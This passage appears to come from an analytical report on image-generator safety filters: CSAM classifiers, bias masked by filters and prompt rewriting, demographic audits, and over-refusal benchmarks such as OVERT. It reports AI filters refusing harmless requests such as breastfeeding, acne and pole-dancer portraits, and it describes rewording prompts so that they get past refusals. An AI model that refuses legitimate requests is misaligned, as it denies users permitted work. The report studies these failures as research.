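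In November 2026 OpenAI released another kind of filter, a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, and offered it free to vetted organisations. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. On that estimate, each flag is about 1 / 0.52, or 1.9, times as likely to be right. The same improvement in the example of a million requests would cut the number of blocks from 59,000 to about 30,700, and the share of blocks that are harmless from 84% to 69%.

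At fal, which hosts image generators, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags were previously unidentified abuse images. Some of the rest may have been known abuse images. At invideo AI, a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.

Low precision is easier to accept in this setting because a missed picture can leave a child unprotected, and a reviewer can check a flagged one before anybody loses an account. When an automatic filter withholds an ordinary picture, usually nobody reviews the decision, and the user may never learn that it was a mistake.

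### Unequal errors

OpenAI also published how well the abuse classifier works for different racial groups, which developers of such tools rarely do. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. Its miss rate for images tagged as Black was therefore about two and a half to four times the rate for the others. If the test images resemble real cases, the classifier protects Black children least.

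Rodriguez and colleagues nonetheless credit OpenAI with revealing the gap. Other developers of such classifiers publish no comparable figures, so nobody can tell whether theirs are fairer. The cause of the gap is unclear. OpenAI depends on data from other organisations, and US racial categories are a poor measure of how people look. A classifier trained on a different collection, such as the British police's database of abuse images, might have quite different gaps.

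These figures cover forbidden pictures that the classifier missed, not harmless ones that it flagged. If a classifier simply gives lower scores to pictures of Black people, it will miss more forbidden pictures of them but also block fewer harmless ones. If it is worse at telling forbidden pictures of Black people from harmless ones, it will make both mistakes more often. An audit therefore needs both the recall and the false positive rate for each group.

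Hao and colleagues came closer to answering the question for nudity. In their test, the gap between women and men changed direction with the wording of the prompt, but they did not establish how many of the blocked pictures were harmless. A more direct audit would give a filter matched pictures, such as women and men of different skin tones in the same swimwear, and compare how often it blocked each group. Rando and colleagues did this on a very small scale when they swapped the names in their prompt about the pool.

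Companies that use someone else's filter may have little information about how well it works. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a moderation model that OpenAI offers developers for free. The model accepts pictures for six of its 13 categories, including sexual content, violence and self-harm, but the document's accuracy figures and discussion of bias cover only text. A start-up that used the model to check pictures could not learn from the document how often it flags harmless ones, or whether it flags pictures of dark-skinned women more often than pictures of light-skinned men.

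Under the definitions, sexual content means content intended to arouse, with an exception for sex education and wellness, so a breastfeeding guide should pass. Violence includes any depiction of death or physical injury. A developer who blocked the whole category would also block first-aid diagrams and most paintings of the crucifixion.

### Live video

An output filter normally checks a picture after it is generated and before the user sees it. Live video has no such gap, because the user watches each frame as the model produces it. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes how the video company Runway designed a filter for the real-time models it was preparing to release. Runway first checks the user's input. During the stream, it sends frames to Zentropi's CoPE-B, a fast moderation model, and stops the video if CoPE-B detects something forbidden. Runway checks the whole video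 again before the user can download or share it.

Each review takes less than half a second on average. CoPE-B has 25.2 billion weights but uses only 3.8 billion of them at a time, which keeps it fast. In Runway's tests, the input check blocked most of the worst material. Borderline inputs sometimes got through and produced glimpses of prohibited content before the stream stopped. McDowell's example is adult female nipples. At 24 frames a second, half a second is about 12 frames. Such a glimpse is a small failure if the viewer asked for the content, but it is more serious if the video shows a real person undressed, because the viewer can record the screen.

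Checking many frames also gives the filter many chances to be wrong. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless frame in a thousand and checks two frames a second. If its errors are independent, the chance that it stops a harmless two-minute video, which takes 240 checks, is 1 − 0.999²⁴⁰, or about 21%. The true chance will be lower, because neighbouring frames look alike and errors will cluster. But a false positive rate that seems negligible for single pictures could still be a nuisance in video. McDowell gives no false positive rate for Runway's system.

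The final check exists because a frame that looks harmless can be part of a harmful video. The filter may also stop a harmless video because one frame looks harmful before later frames explain it. If a mother unbuttons her shirt and then starts to feed her baby, the filter could end the video before the baby appears.

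## How filters can hide biased data and weak models

An output filter that withholds a bad picture doesn't change the model that drew it. The model may draw the same thing for the next user who sends a similar prompt, and the filter has to catch it again. The masking argument is that a filter makes the product look better than the model is, because it changes what users see without changing the data or the model. This applies to prompt filters, prompt rewriting and output filters. Data filtering and concept erasure do change the model, although data filtering can add a bias of its own, as OpenAI found with DALL·E 2.

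Suppose a model draws 1,000 pictures, 100 of which demean the people in them. An output filter stops 80 of these and, by mistake, 45 harmless ones:

| | Demeaning | Harmless | Total | Demeaning share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model draws | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Filter withholds | 80 | 45 | 125 | 64% |
| Users see | 20 | 855 | 875 | 2.3% |

Users cannot tell this product from an unfiltered one whose model draws demeaning pictures 2.3% of the time. The difference matters when the filter is missing or fails, for instance because a developer runs the model without it or a user writes in a language the filter handles badly. This product's rate then rises to 10%, while the unfiltered product's stays at 2.3%.

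The overall rate can also hide which groups the errors affect. Suppose that one ethnic group appears in 200 of the 1,000 pictures, and that the filter withholds only pictures from those 200. Of the 875 pictures that remain, 75 show the group, so its share falls from 20% to 8.6% even as the overall rate improves. If the 20 demeaning pictures that got through also show this group, 27% of its remaining pictures are demeaning.

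### Blocking what a system handles badly

The best-known precedent comes from Google Photos, an app that sorts pictures rather than generating them. In 2015, soon after its release, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and removed the label, a step Android Authority described as at least a temporary solution.

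The block was still there eight years later. The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) reports a test with 44 pictures, in which Google's app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Apple's app had the same gap. Two former Google employees blamed the original error on a training collection with too few photographs of Black people, a cause nobody could have learned from the missing label. A Google spokesman said the benefit of labelling apes did not outweigh the risk of harm.

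Google also said that it had since made its image collections more diverse, so the block may have stayed in place after the fault was fixed. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, speculated that Google and Apple could by then tell apes from people but feared damage to their reputations if they got it wrong again. When the newspaper showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a separate search tool, Lens returned photographs of other gorillas but did not name the animal. A filter can hide a repaired model as well as a faulty one, so outsiders can't tell whether the fault has been fixed.

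The provider of an image generator could do the same by refusing prompts that name a group its model tends to caricature. Complaints about caricatures would stop, but users could no longer make pictures of that group. That is a much greater loss than a missing label for apes, which few people need.

### Adding demographic words to prompts

In July 2022 OpenAI introduced a technique for DALL·E 2 that applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". Users were then 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI didn't say how many users had said so before the change. If the figure compares two shares of users, it could describe a rise from 1% to 12%, or at most from 8.3% to 100%.

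OpenAI said only that it applied the technique "at the system level". A later version is better documented. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) recounts a description by the researchers Vincent Conitzer and Derek Leben of instructions that Leben had extracted from ChatGPT in December 2023. The instructions required the chatbot to specify each person's gender and ancestry, and to choose among ancestries with "EQUAL probability". The rule was gone a month later. In January 2024 a developer complained that DALL·E 3 had rewritten a request about a girl called Kate cooking with friends so that the children were Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern.

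Words like these can change the results a great deal without any change to the model. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, Peinl (2025) had a language model modify prompts for Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, and got significantly more varied pictures. The method worked particularly well for the less advanced generators, so it would tend to make the gap between a weak model and a better one less visible. It had limits with disability, and the results sometimes departed from what an elaborate prompt asked for.

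Other models respond less predictably. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) tested controlled prompts for five occupations. With these prompts, Google's Imagen 4.0 and Stable Diffusion XL Turbo drew much more varied people, DALL·E 3's pictures barely changed, and Grok-2 Image often overcorrected until its pictures were uniform again.

Adding a group's name also doesn't correct how the model draws that group. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 27 generators, including GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, for images of people of 14 named ethnicities and nationalities in eight occupations, without mentioning looks. They then scored the faces with three programs that predict human ratings of attractiveness. Faces from prompts for Nigerian, Black and Ethiopian people scored lowest on all three, with Nigerians last.

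Such programs may be biased themselves, so the team also ran them on photographs of real people. On one program's scores, the gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 in the photographs and 0.61 in the generated pictures. On another's, it was 0.38 and 0.74. The generators therefore seem to add to any gap the programs create. The scores match human ratings only moderately, and the study does not identify the cause of the added gap. A provider that measured diversity by counting faces would miss this problem.

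Prompt rewriting can even make a product more stereotyped than its image model. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* used 280 everyday scenes, such as "a living room", each in 31 combinations of language and place. The rewriting step added snow and pine trees to Finnish scenes about advertising, politics and family life. To separate the effects of rewriting from those of the image model, the team gave the original and rewritten prompts to two open models that do no rewriting. Kangaroos and the outback became typical of the Australian pictures only after rewriting. Indian pictures contained bindis and dhotis with either set of prompts, so those stereotypes came partly from the image models.

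This main test covered only four English-speaking contexts, but it is the right kind of test for the masking argument.

### Gemini in February 2024

In early February 2024, Google added image generation to its chatbot Gemini, including images of people, using a model called Imagen 2. The results caused an outcry within three weeks. Gizmodo (2024) describes images of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers, and apparent refusals to draw white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

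The next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan gave the example of a user who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog" and should have got exactly that.

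Raghavan did not say whether the tuning changed the prompts, the model or both. Any rule that ignores context would have a similar effect. Suppose a rule picks each person's ancestry from five equally likely groups, one of them white. A picture of four Vikings would show four white people only once in 625 attempts on average, since (1/5)⁴ = 1/625.

Many people took the pictures as evidence of Google's politics. They matter to the masking argument because Google had adjusted who appeared in them, and the adjustment became obvious only where it was absurd. Users would have had no reason to notice it in pictures of football players or dog walkers. Raghavan's account doesn't describe what Imagen 2 drew without the tuning, so the case doesn't show how biased the underlying model was.

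Google promised extensive testing before it would let Gemini draw people again. In a note to staff that NPR (2024) reviewed, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called Gemini's responses "completely unacceptable" and announced structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more adversarial testing. Both promises concerned procedure, and neither committed Google to publishing what its models draw by default, with or without tuning.

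### What current models draw by default

Two years later an outside audit found that a Google model had a very different default. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, sent four neutral prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", to Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, 400 times each. Software classified the faces:

| | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
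|---|---|---|
| Women | 93.7% | 29.4% |
| White | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Black | 0% | 2.4% |
| Asian | 0% | 0.4% |
| Average apparent age | 26.5 | 31.7 |

If one company had owned both models and published only the combined result, 61.5% women, the models' output would have looked fairly balanced. The prompt's wording also affected the results, with GPT Image 1.5 drawing men for 99.2% of "a human being" prompts but women for 72.5% of "someone" prompts.

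The software's racial labels are crude, and Gemini's faces had more medium skin tones than the 95.9% figure suggests. Balestrio also used the companies' developer interfaces, so people who use the Gemini app or ChatGPT may get different results. But the results show that the models themselves still have the problem behind the 2022 and 2024 interventions.

Audits of occupations suggest the same pattern for gender. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) ran four generations of Stable Diffusion on their own computer, where no provider could rewrite the prompts. Across 20 occupations, the share of men in the pictures was 77.0% in version 1.5, 77.3% in 2.1, 81.0% in XL and 70.1% in 3 Medium. Women are 48% of American scientists, but between 1% and 18% of the scientists in the pictures. In a small comparison on five occupations, the share of men was 68.5% for OpenAI's GPT-image-1 and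 84.5% for the open models. GPT-image-1 is a commercial product, while the open models ran without anything added, so the difference could come from better training or from a layer added on top of the model.

The clearest sign of such a layer is in an audit of somewhat older models. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, generated 21,140 pictures from prompts about 151 occupations and measured the share of faces that software classed as white:

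| Model | English prompts | German prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 43% | 46% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 68% | 97% |
| Midjourney v6.1 | 70% | 81% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 87% | 94% |
| Playground v2.5 | 91% | 88% |

DALL·E 3 was the only model below 50%, and it also drew men and women about equally often. OpenAI was rewriting prompts partly to offset the model's disproportionately white default. The audit did not include DALL·E 3 without the rewriting, so the size of the effect is unknown. But DALL·E 3 is probably the best example of a product that looks more balanced than its underlying model. It also shows the benefit, since a German teacher who asked for a picture of an accountant got a wider range of people from DALL·E 3 than from its rivals.

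### Testing only the pictures that pass

Outsiders rarely see a commercial model's training data. Katirai and colleagues point out that companies have little incentive to publish details of datasets they invested heavily in, so researchers often have to infer faults in the data from the pictures the model generates. If the provider has filtered those pictures or rewritten the prompts, that evidence is distorted.

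The Midjourney dataset *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) shows how selecting pictures can hide a model's bias. Its creators first ran 134 prompts that did not specify gender, and Midjourney drew a man in 73.9% of the results. They left those pictures out of the release. The published part includes portraits of 64 occupations, each with one woman and one man, and anyone who examined only these would conclude that Midjourney treats the sexes equally. The balanced set is safe to use because its creators also reported the 73.9% figure.

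OpenAI's April 2026 system card gives the rate of forbidden pictures before filtering, which was 22.0% in ordinary mode. If the filters had blocked only forbidden pictures, 1.1% of the remaining ones would have broken the rules. The September card reports only final outcomes, so readers can no longer calculate how often the model itself drew something forbidden. Neither card reports who appears in pictures when the prompt names no group.

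Providers can also pass a test by preparing for its wording. If every auditor asks for "a photo of a doctor", a rule that varies the doctors will produce a good score, even if "a tired doctor after a night shift" still produces a white man every time. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) describes a way to find such prompts automatically. A language model extends a prompt word by word, while simple classifiers use the image model's internal activations to score how biased the images are likely to be. The search favours natural wording that is likely to produce biased images, and its results show that subtle changes in phrasing can greatly amplify bias. Outsiders can't run it on a closed product because it needs access to the model's internals.

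### A stopgap or concealment

Margaret Mitchell, a co-founder of Google's Ethical AI group, worked with the Photos team after the 2015 incident and supported removing the gorilla label, "at least for a while". She told The New York Times to weigh how often anybody needs to label a gorilla against the harm of repeating a racist insult. With billions of users, even a very rare error will reach somebody. This is a good argument, and it also applies to image generators. Retraining may take months, and leaving a known insult in the product during that time would harm the people it demeans for the sake of the provider's openness about its model.

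Gathering more data can also cause harm. In 2019 Google tried to improve face recognition on its phones by collecting more scans of people with dark skin, and its contractors reportedly targeted homeless people and students.

The argument justifies using a filter while the model is being repaired, but not keeping the model's own error rate private. Once complaints stop, a provider has less reason to pay for retraining, though none of the cases above proves that a filter delayed a repair. OpenAI publicly announced its 2022 technique and said it was still researching bias in the training data, so it is hard to describe this as concealment.

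What separates the two is whether the model improves behind the filter. Take the product from the first example and two possible versions of its next release. In one, the provider retrains the model and keeps the filter. In the other, it keeps the model and makes the filter stricter:

| Per 1,000 pictures | First release | Retrained model, same filter | Same model, stricter filter |
|---|---|---|---|
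| Demeaning pictures drawn | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Demeaning pictures withheld | 80 | 40 | 90 |
| Harmless pictures withheld | 45 | 48 | 90 |
| Demeaning share of what users see | 2.3% | 1.1% | 1.2% |

Users would see nearly the same improvement in both cases. Only figures measured before filtering show that one provider halved the fault while the other doubled the number of harmless pictures it withholds.

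A provider could therefore show that a filter is a stopgap by publishing results for each release with the filter on and off, broken down by group, and the number of harmless pictures withheld. For prompt rewriting, it could report who appears with the original and the rewritten prompts. For a blocked subject, it could state the reason and a date for testing the subject again. Users of Google Photos knew of no such date. The April 2026 card shows that OpenAI already collects similar figures for forbidden content, so cost is a weak excuse for not collecting them for demographics.

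When a company also releases its model's weights, outsiders can make part of the comparison themselves. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tests Alibaba's commercial Qwen image editor alongside the open model it is based on, to see what the company's own checks add. Even then, some blocked requests returned only "Error code: 404", with no cause given. Researchers studying closed products can see only what the company chooses to expose, and the company can withdraw that access. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* was going to include xAI's generator but had to drop it because xAI no longer let developers see the rewritten prompts.

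## Which harmless requests are refused

Anyone with an account can test a closed image generator by sending it harmless requests and counting the refusals, but it is hard to agree on which requests are harmless. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), a benchmark for output filters, includes a policy that it labels moderate and "industry standard". This policy classes a photograph of Michelangelo's *David* and a picture of a mother breastfeeding as safe. But it also classes any picture with clearly visible genitals as unsafe, which seems to rule out *David*. Researchers who measure over-refusal have to decide such cases themselves, and their results depend partly on those decisions.

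### Building the OVERT benchmark

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, collected 4,600 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as one for a stage production of *Macbeth* with a bloody dagger. The prompts cover nine categories, from privacy and copyright to self-harm and violence. The team built the set in four steps:

1. They took harmless questions that overcautious chatbots tend to refuse from WildGuardMix, a collection for testing chatbots.
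2. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, turned the questions into requests for pictures. A question about James Bond's driving licence number became a request for Bond's driving record. For violence and discrimination, where the original questions were too mild or too odd, Gemini wrote new prompts from examples.
3. Gemini labelled every prompt as harmful or harmless, and the team discarded the harmful ones and the near-duplicates.
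4. They put each remaining prompt to another model, Chameleon, eight times and kept it only if Chameleon refused often enough. The threshold ranged from 12.5% of the tries for privacy to 100% for illegal activities.

Gemini both wrote and screened the prompts, so two members of the team checked 100 from each category by hand. They agreed with more than 92% of Gemini's "harmless" labels in every category.

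The OVERT team kept these prompts because a model had refused them, so the results don't show how often ordinary requests are refused. OpenAI's own 2025 test of a later model, which used prompts that resembled real use, implied a refusal rate below 1%. OVERT is better suited to comparing generators and finding the subjects each one handles badly.

### Five generators compared

The team ran the main test on 1,800 of the prompts, 200 from each category. They also had Gemini write harmful counterparts and kept 1,785 of them. The counterpart of the *Macbeth* prompt is a request for a photograph of a crime scene with a body.

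| | Refused harmless prompts | Refused harmful prompts | Difference (points) | Safe results on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 24.6 | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 18.7 | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 19.5 | 57.5% |
| DALL·E 3 by programming interface | 18.5% | 57.2% | 38.7 | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.0 | 19.5% |

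A result counts as safe if the generator refused the request or if at least two of three AI judges rated the picture harmless. The team ran FLUX1.1 Pro at its strictest setting, so most FLUX1.1 Pro users would probably get fewer refusals. Stable Diffusion 3.5 had only an output filter, which checks mainly for sexual content and blocked almost nothing.

The averages conceal large differences between subjects. These are the refusal rates for harmless prompts, in per cent:

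| Category | Imagen 3 | DALL·E 3 by interface | DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | FLUX1.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details (James Bond's driving record) | 36.0 | 7.5 | 88.0 | 14.5 |
| Public information (Buckingham Palace's visiting hours) | 17.5 | 22.0 | 91.0 | 3.0 |
| Copyrighted material | 9.5 | 5.5 | 47.0 | 3.0 |
| Discrimination | 13.0 | 11.0 | 28.0 | 34.5 |
| Self-harm | 18.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 35.0 |
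| Sexual content | 68.0 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 62.0 |
| Illegal activities | 48.0 | 42.5 | 74.0 | 72.5 |
| Unethical or unsafe acts | 19.5 | 20.0 | 57.0 | 12.5 |
| Violence | 32.5 | 15.0 | 34.0 | 86.5 |

FLUX1.1 Pro checks the finished picture, and its refusals depend on what the picture shows. It withheld most of the pictures from harmless requests for violent scenes, but hardly any involving copyright or public information, where the possible offence isn't visible.

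Not every refusal in the table is clearly a mistake. Cheng and colleagues assumed that using copyrighted characters for teaching is fair, but a cautious provider might disagree. The AI judges flagged up to 24.5% of the results for the supposedly harmless copyright prompts. The refusals for illegal activities are harder to defend, because FLUX1.1 Pro and DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused more of the harmless prompts than of the harmful ones. One refused prompt described a video game scene in which the player plans heroin smuggling routes, while the harmful version, with smugglers charting the routes in a real warehouse, was accepted.

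### One model, two refusal rates

DALL·E 3 refused 18.5% of the harmless prompts when used through the programming interface for developers and 51.7% when used in ChatGPT. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the filters are the same but that OpenAI applies a stricter policy to the general public. The breakdown by subject supports part of this explanation. The two versions refused prompts about sexual content and self-harm at almost the same rate, and nearly two-thirds of the gap comes from prompts about personal details, public information and copyright.

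The team tested only 100 prompts per category in ChatGPT, but the gap between 7.5% and 88% is far too large to be chance. It looks more like extra caution about privacy and copyright, where third parties might complain, than a general increase in strictness, which would probably have affected sexual content too. It could also come from the chat model, which decides whether to pass a request on and may have learned to avoid personal information in text. In either case, OpenAI could have given ChatGPT users the more permissive version, since it was already selling it to developers.

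### Whether safety requires over-refusal

Generators that gave more safe results on harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Cheng and colleagues report a Spearman rank correlation of 0.898 between the two and call the trade-off fundamental. This coefficient compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. If d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items, then (without ties)

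ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n × (n² − 1)]

The averages for the five generators give a weaker correlation. The order from fewest to most refusals of harmless prompts is Stable Diffusion 3.5, DALL·E 3 by interface, Imagen 3, FLUX1.1 Pro and DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT. In the ranking by safe results, DALL·E 3 by interface moves from second place to fourth, Imagen 3 from third to second, and FLUX1.1 Pro from fourth to third. The squared differences in rank add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70.

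The published figure is probably higher because it treats a generator's results on different subjects as separate data points. Every generator except Stable Diffusion 3.5 refused many sexual prompts, both harmless and harmful. That strengthens the correlation, but it doesn't show that a safer provider must refuse more harmless requests. Some of the correlation also results from how safety is measured, because every refusal of a harmful prompt counts as a safe result. A generator that refused half of all prompts at random would look both safer and more overcautious than one that accepted everything.

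The difference between a filter's refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts is a better guide to how well it distinguishes them. For DALL·E 3 accessed through its interface, the difference was 38.7 percentage points, about twice the figure for FLUX1.1 Pro or Imagen 3. It was also safer than both and refused fewer harmless prompts, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to its more advanced text filter. Improving a filter can reduce both kinds of error, whereas moving its threshold only reduces one by increasing the other.

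Newer filters also do better on these prompts. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) describes one that can stop an unsafe picture while it is being generated. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it wrongly stopped 5.27% of OVERT's harmless prompts, the lowest rate of the seven methods compared. But the filter had first been adapted to 200 prompts from the same benchmark, so it would probably make more mistakes on other kinds of prompts.

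### Rewording prompts to get them through

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether rewording harmless prompts could stop them from being refused. They asked Gemini to reword the prompts about sexual content and illegal activities while keeping the meaning as far as possible. Sometimes Gemini added a safe context, such as an educational purpose, which generally preserved the meaning. In other cases it replaced the sensitive words, which often changed the meaning. People who compared the versions judged that only 66.2% of the sexual-content prompts and 44.0% of the illegal-activity prompts kept their meaning.

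Refusals fell, in some cases almost to zero, but some prompts lost their meaning, and a picture of something else is of little use to the person who asked. The last column below estimates how many prompts passed and kept their meaning, assuming that losing it did not affect a prompt's chance of passing.

| | Accepted as written | Accepted after rewording | Accepted with the meaning intact |
|---|---|---|---|
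| Sexual content, Imagen 3 | 32% | 50% | 33% |
| Sexual content, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 64% | 93% | 62% |
| Sexual content, FLUX1.1 Pro | 38% | 58% | 38% |
| Illegal activities, Imagen 3 | 52% | 98% | 43% |
| Illegal activities, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 26% | 97% | 43% |
| Illegal activities, FLUX1.1 Pro | 28% | 54% | 24% |

On this estimate, rewording every prompt clearly helped in only one of six cases. Rewording only the prompts that the provider was about to refuse would work better. For Imagen 3 and illegal activities, that would raise the share of usable results from 52% to about 73%. *SafeEditor* (2025) uses OVERT to test a different remedy, which is to edit the finished picture instead of withholding it.

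### The 2024 audit of stigmatised subjects

A language model wrote OVERT's prompts, and few of them are simple requests for a picture of a person. In 2024 Riccio and colleagues wrote 161 prompts about subjects for which people face social stigma, most of them for a "hyperrealistic" portrait or scene. They sent each prompt to five models: Midjourney, DALL·E 3 through Microsoft's Image Creator, and three from Stability AI. Of the 805 attempts, 24.17% were moderated in some way.

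The published list marks every prompt that at least one model moderated, 88 in all. Sorted by subject, the main groups are:

| Subject | Moderated at least once | Moderated, for example | Never moderated, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | 6 of 6 | anorexia, syphilis, AIDS | – |
| Presidents and officials | 12 of 13 | a liberal president, a Nazi official | a communist dictator |
| Artistic nudity | 25 of 30 | a life drawing class | Klimt's *The Kiss* |
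| Reproduction and women's health | 8 of 10 | birth, breastfeeding, menstruation | menopause |
| Physical appearance | 4 of 5 | obesity, severe acne, tattoos | gender non-conforming appearance |
| Legal and illegal occupations | 9 of 16 | a pole dancer, a sniper | a mafia boss, a janitor |
| Ethnicity and religion | 3 of 20 | a person from Gaza | a person from Israel |
| Education | 0 of 5 | – | a person with a low IQ |

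Two models generated a picture of an obese person but withheld it as NSFW, and two did the same with severe acne. Stable Diffusion 3 did both. A user illustrating a skin care leaflet could therefore have a picture of acne blocked as unfit to view.

**Illness.** Four of the five models blocked prompts about syphilis and anorexia. The models restricted Ebola prompts less, with DALL·E 3 only returning fewer pictures than usual. Only OpenAI's written rules listed health as a forbidden category, but Stable Diffusion 3 moderated these prompts most often, so the written rules were a poor guide to which prompts would fail.

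**Birth and breastfeeding.** Only DALL·E 3 returned pictures when asked for a person giving birth, and both were wrong, so a shortage of training pictures may be part of the problem. Midjourney rejected the prompts about birth and menstruation, although it was the only model that didn't block "a breastfeeding baby". Riccio and colleagues argue that such refusals treat natural processes as shameful and could make it harder for women to talk about their health. That is plausible, but the audit didn't measure effects on users.

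**Pole dancers and mafia bosses.** The four models that blocked the pole dancer also blocked an exotic dancer, and all five blocked an online sex worker. All five accepted the mafia boss, an assassin and a smuggler. Riccio and colleagues see a gender bias here, because the filters sexualise a legal job and accept a violent criminal. A less damning explanation is that the filters are meant to stop forbidden pictures, and a portrait of a pole dancer may well show a lot of skin, while a mafia boss is usually shown as a man in a suit. But the models rejected the dancers before drawing anything, so they blocked fully clothed dancers as well.

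Only DALL·E 3 moderated political figures. It refused to draw a fascist president, drew a nationalist president but withheld the result, and showed a black screen for an environmentalist one. Six of the 12 prompts counted as moderated, including those for a liberal and a conservative president, still produced pictures, but fewer than the usual four. Including them in the count overstates the political filtering.

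The models blocked the word "nude" even in a request for a new version of Modigliani's *Reclining Nude*. DALL·E 3 moderated 83% of the prompts about artistic nudity in some way. None of the models moderated a prompt for ancient sculptures from Khajuraho, an Indian temple site famous for its erotic carvings, presumably because that prompt contains no suspicious word.

### How far to trust the audit

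Each model got each prompt only once, so chance probably explains some of the results. At least one model moderated "a weed seller", but none moderated "a marihuana seller". Similarly, a very sad person was moderated, but a very happy one was not. Moderation also affected a person reading the Koran in public but not people reading the Bible or the Torah. That difference would be serious if it held up, but one attempt per model is too few to tell. Greene and colleagues later found that DALL·E 3 often reversed its decision on the same prompt from one week to the next.

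"At least once" is also a low threshold. If each of five models wrongly moderated 10% of harmless prompts at random, 41% of the prompts (1 − 0.9⁵) would be moderated at least once. The findings on which four or five models agreed are much stronger, but three of the models come from Stability AI and may share filters, so agreement among four could involve only two companies.

The prompts came from the literature on stigma, the researchers' own experience and suggestions from ChatGPT. Riccio and colleagues describe them as illustrative case studies, so the 24.17% is not an estimate of how often generators refuse people in general. The figure would have been lower if more of the prompts had been for janitors and fewer for nudes.

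Riccio and colleagues used DALL·E 3 through a Microsoft product, so either company's filters could have caused the refusals. This weakens their view that the political moderation is consistent with OpenAI's ban on political content. Microsoft's published rules did not mention politics, so if its filters caused the refusals, Microsoft was enforcing an unwritten rule.

### Transgender and non-binary people

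The most direct evidence on transgender and non-binary people comes from an older study, *Stereotypes and Smut* (Ungless, Ross and Lauscher, 2023). It inserted terms for gender identities into ten simple templates and ran the resulting 231 prompts through DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stable Diffusion's safety checker blacked out pictures for "transgender" more often than for any other identity. The same prompt could yield three pictures and one black square, so the words alone did not trigger the checker.

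DALL·E 2 refused several prompts for a smiling transgender person stroking a dog on a couch but accepted the same scene with "man", "woman" or "person". Ungless and colleagues think the combination of "stroking" with a gender term set off the filter. The filter also refused some versions with "cisgender" (having a gender that matches the sex recorded at birth), so it may have been reacting to anything that looked like "sex" or "gender" rather than to transgender people in particular.

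Ungless and colleagues conclude that the filters probably add to the erasure of these groups and often fail to stop harmful pictures. Six annotators found actual or implied nudity in 12% of the pictures for trans identities, significantly more than in pictures of men and women whose prompts didn't mention being trans or cisgender. Some of the blackouts may therefore have been justified, because the model sexualised transgender people. Switching off the filter would have revealed those pictures without fixing the model. In the study's survey, non-cisgender people widely rejected simple rules for limiting offensive content and asked instead for better training data, a say in development and settings they could adjust.

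By 2024 there were signs of improvement, though they come from only three prompts. None of the five models in the audit by Riccio and colleagues moderated requests for images of a person undergoing gender transition, a person with a gender non-conforming appearance or an LGBTQ+ advocate.

Research on other kinds of moderation gives some reason for continued concern. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial text moderation services and found that they rely heavily on group names. They tend to flag neutral descriptions that mention gay people or Muslims, and to miss hateful messages in coded language. An image generator that used such a service to filter prompts would probably reject some requests for innocent portraits. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants argued that social media classifiers flag queer bodies regardless of context, including those of drag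 performers and transgender creators. Their argument is informed opinion about a related technology, not a measurement of image generators.

### The comparison with image search

Riccio and colleagues contrast these refusals with Google's image search, where the SafeSearch filter is optional. They accept that generators may need stricter rules, because newly made pictures could spread falsehoods or reinforce stereotypes.

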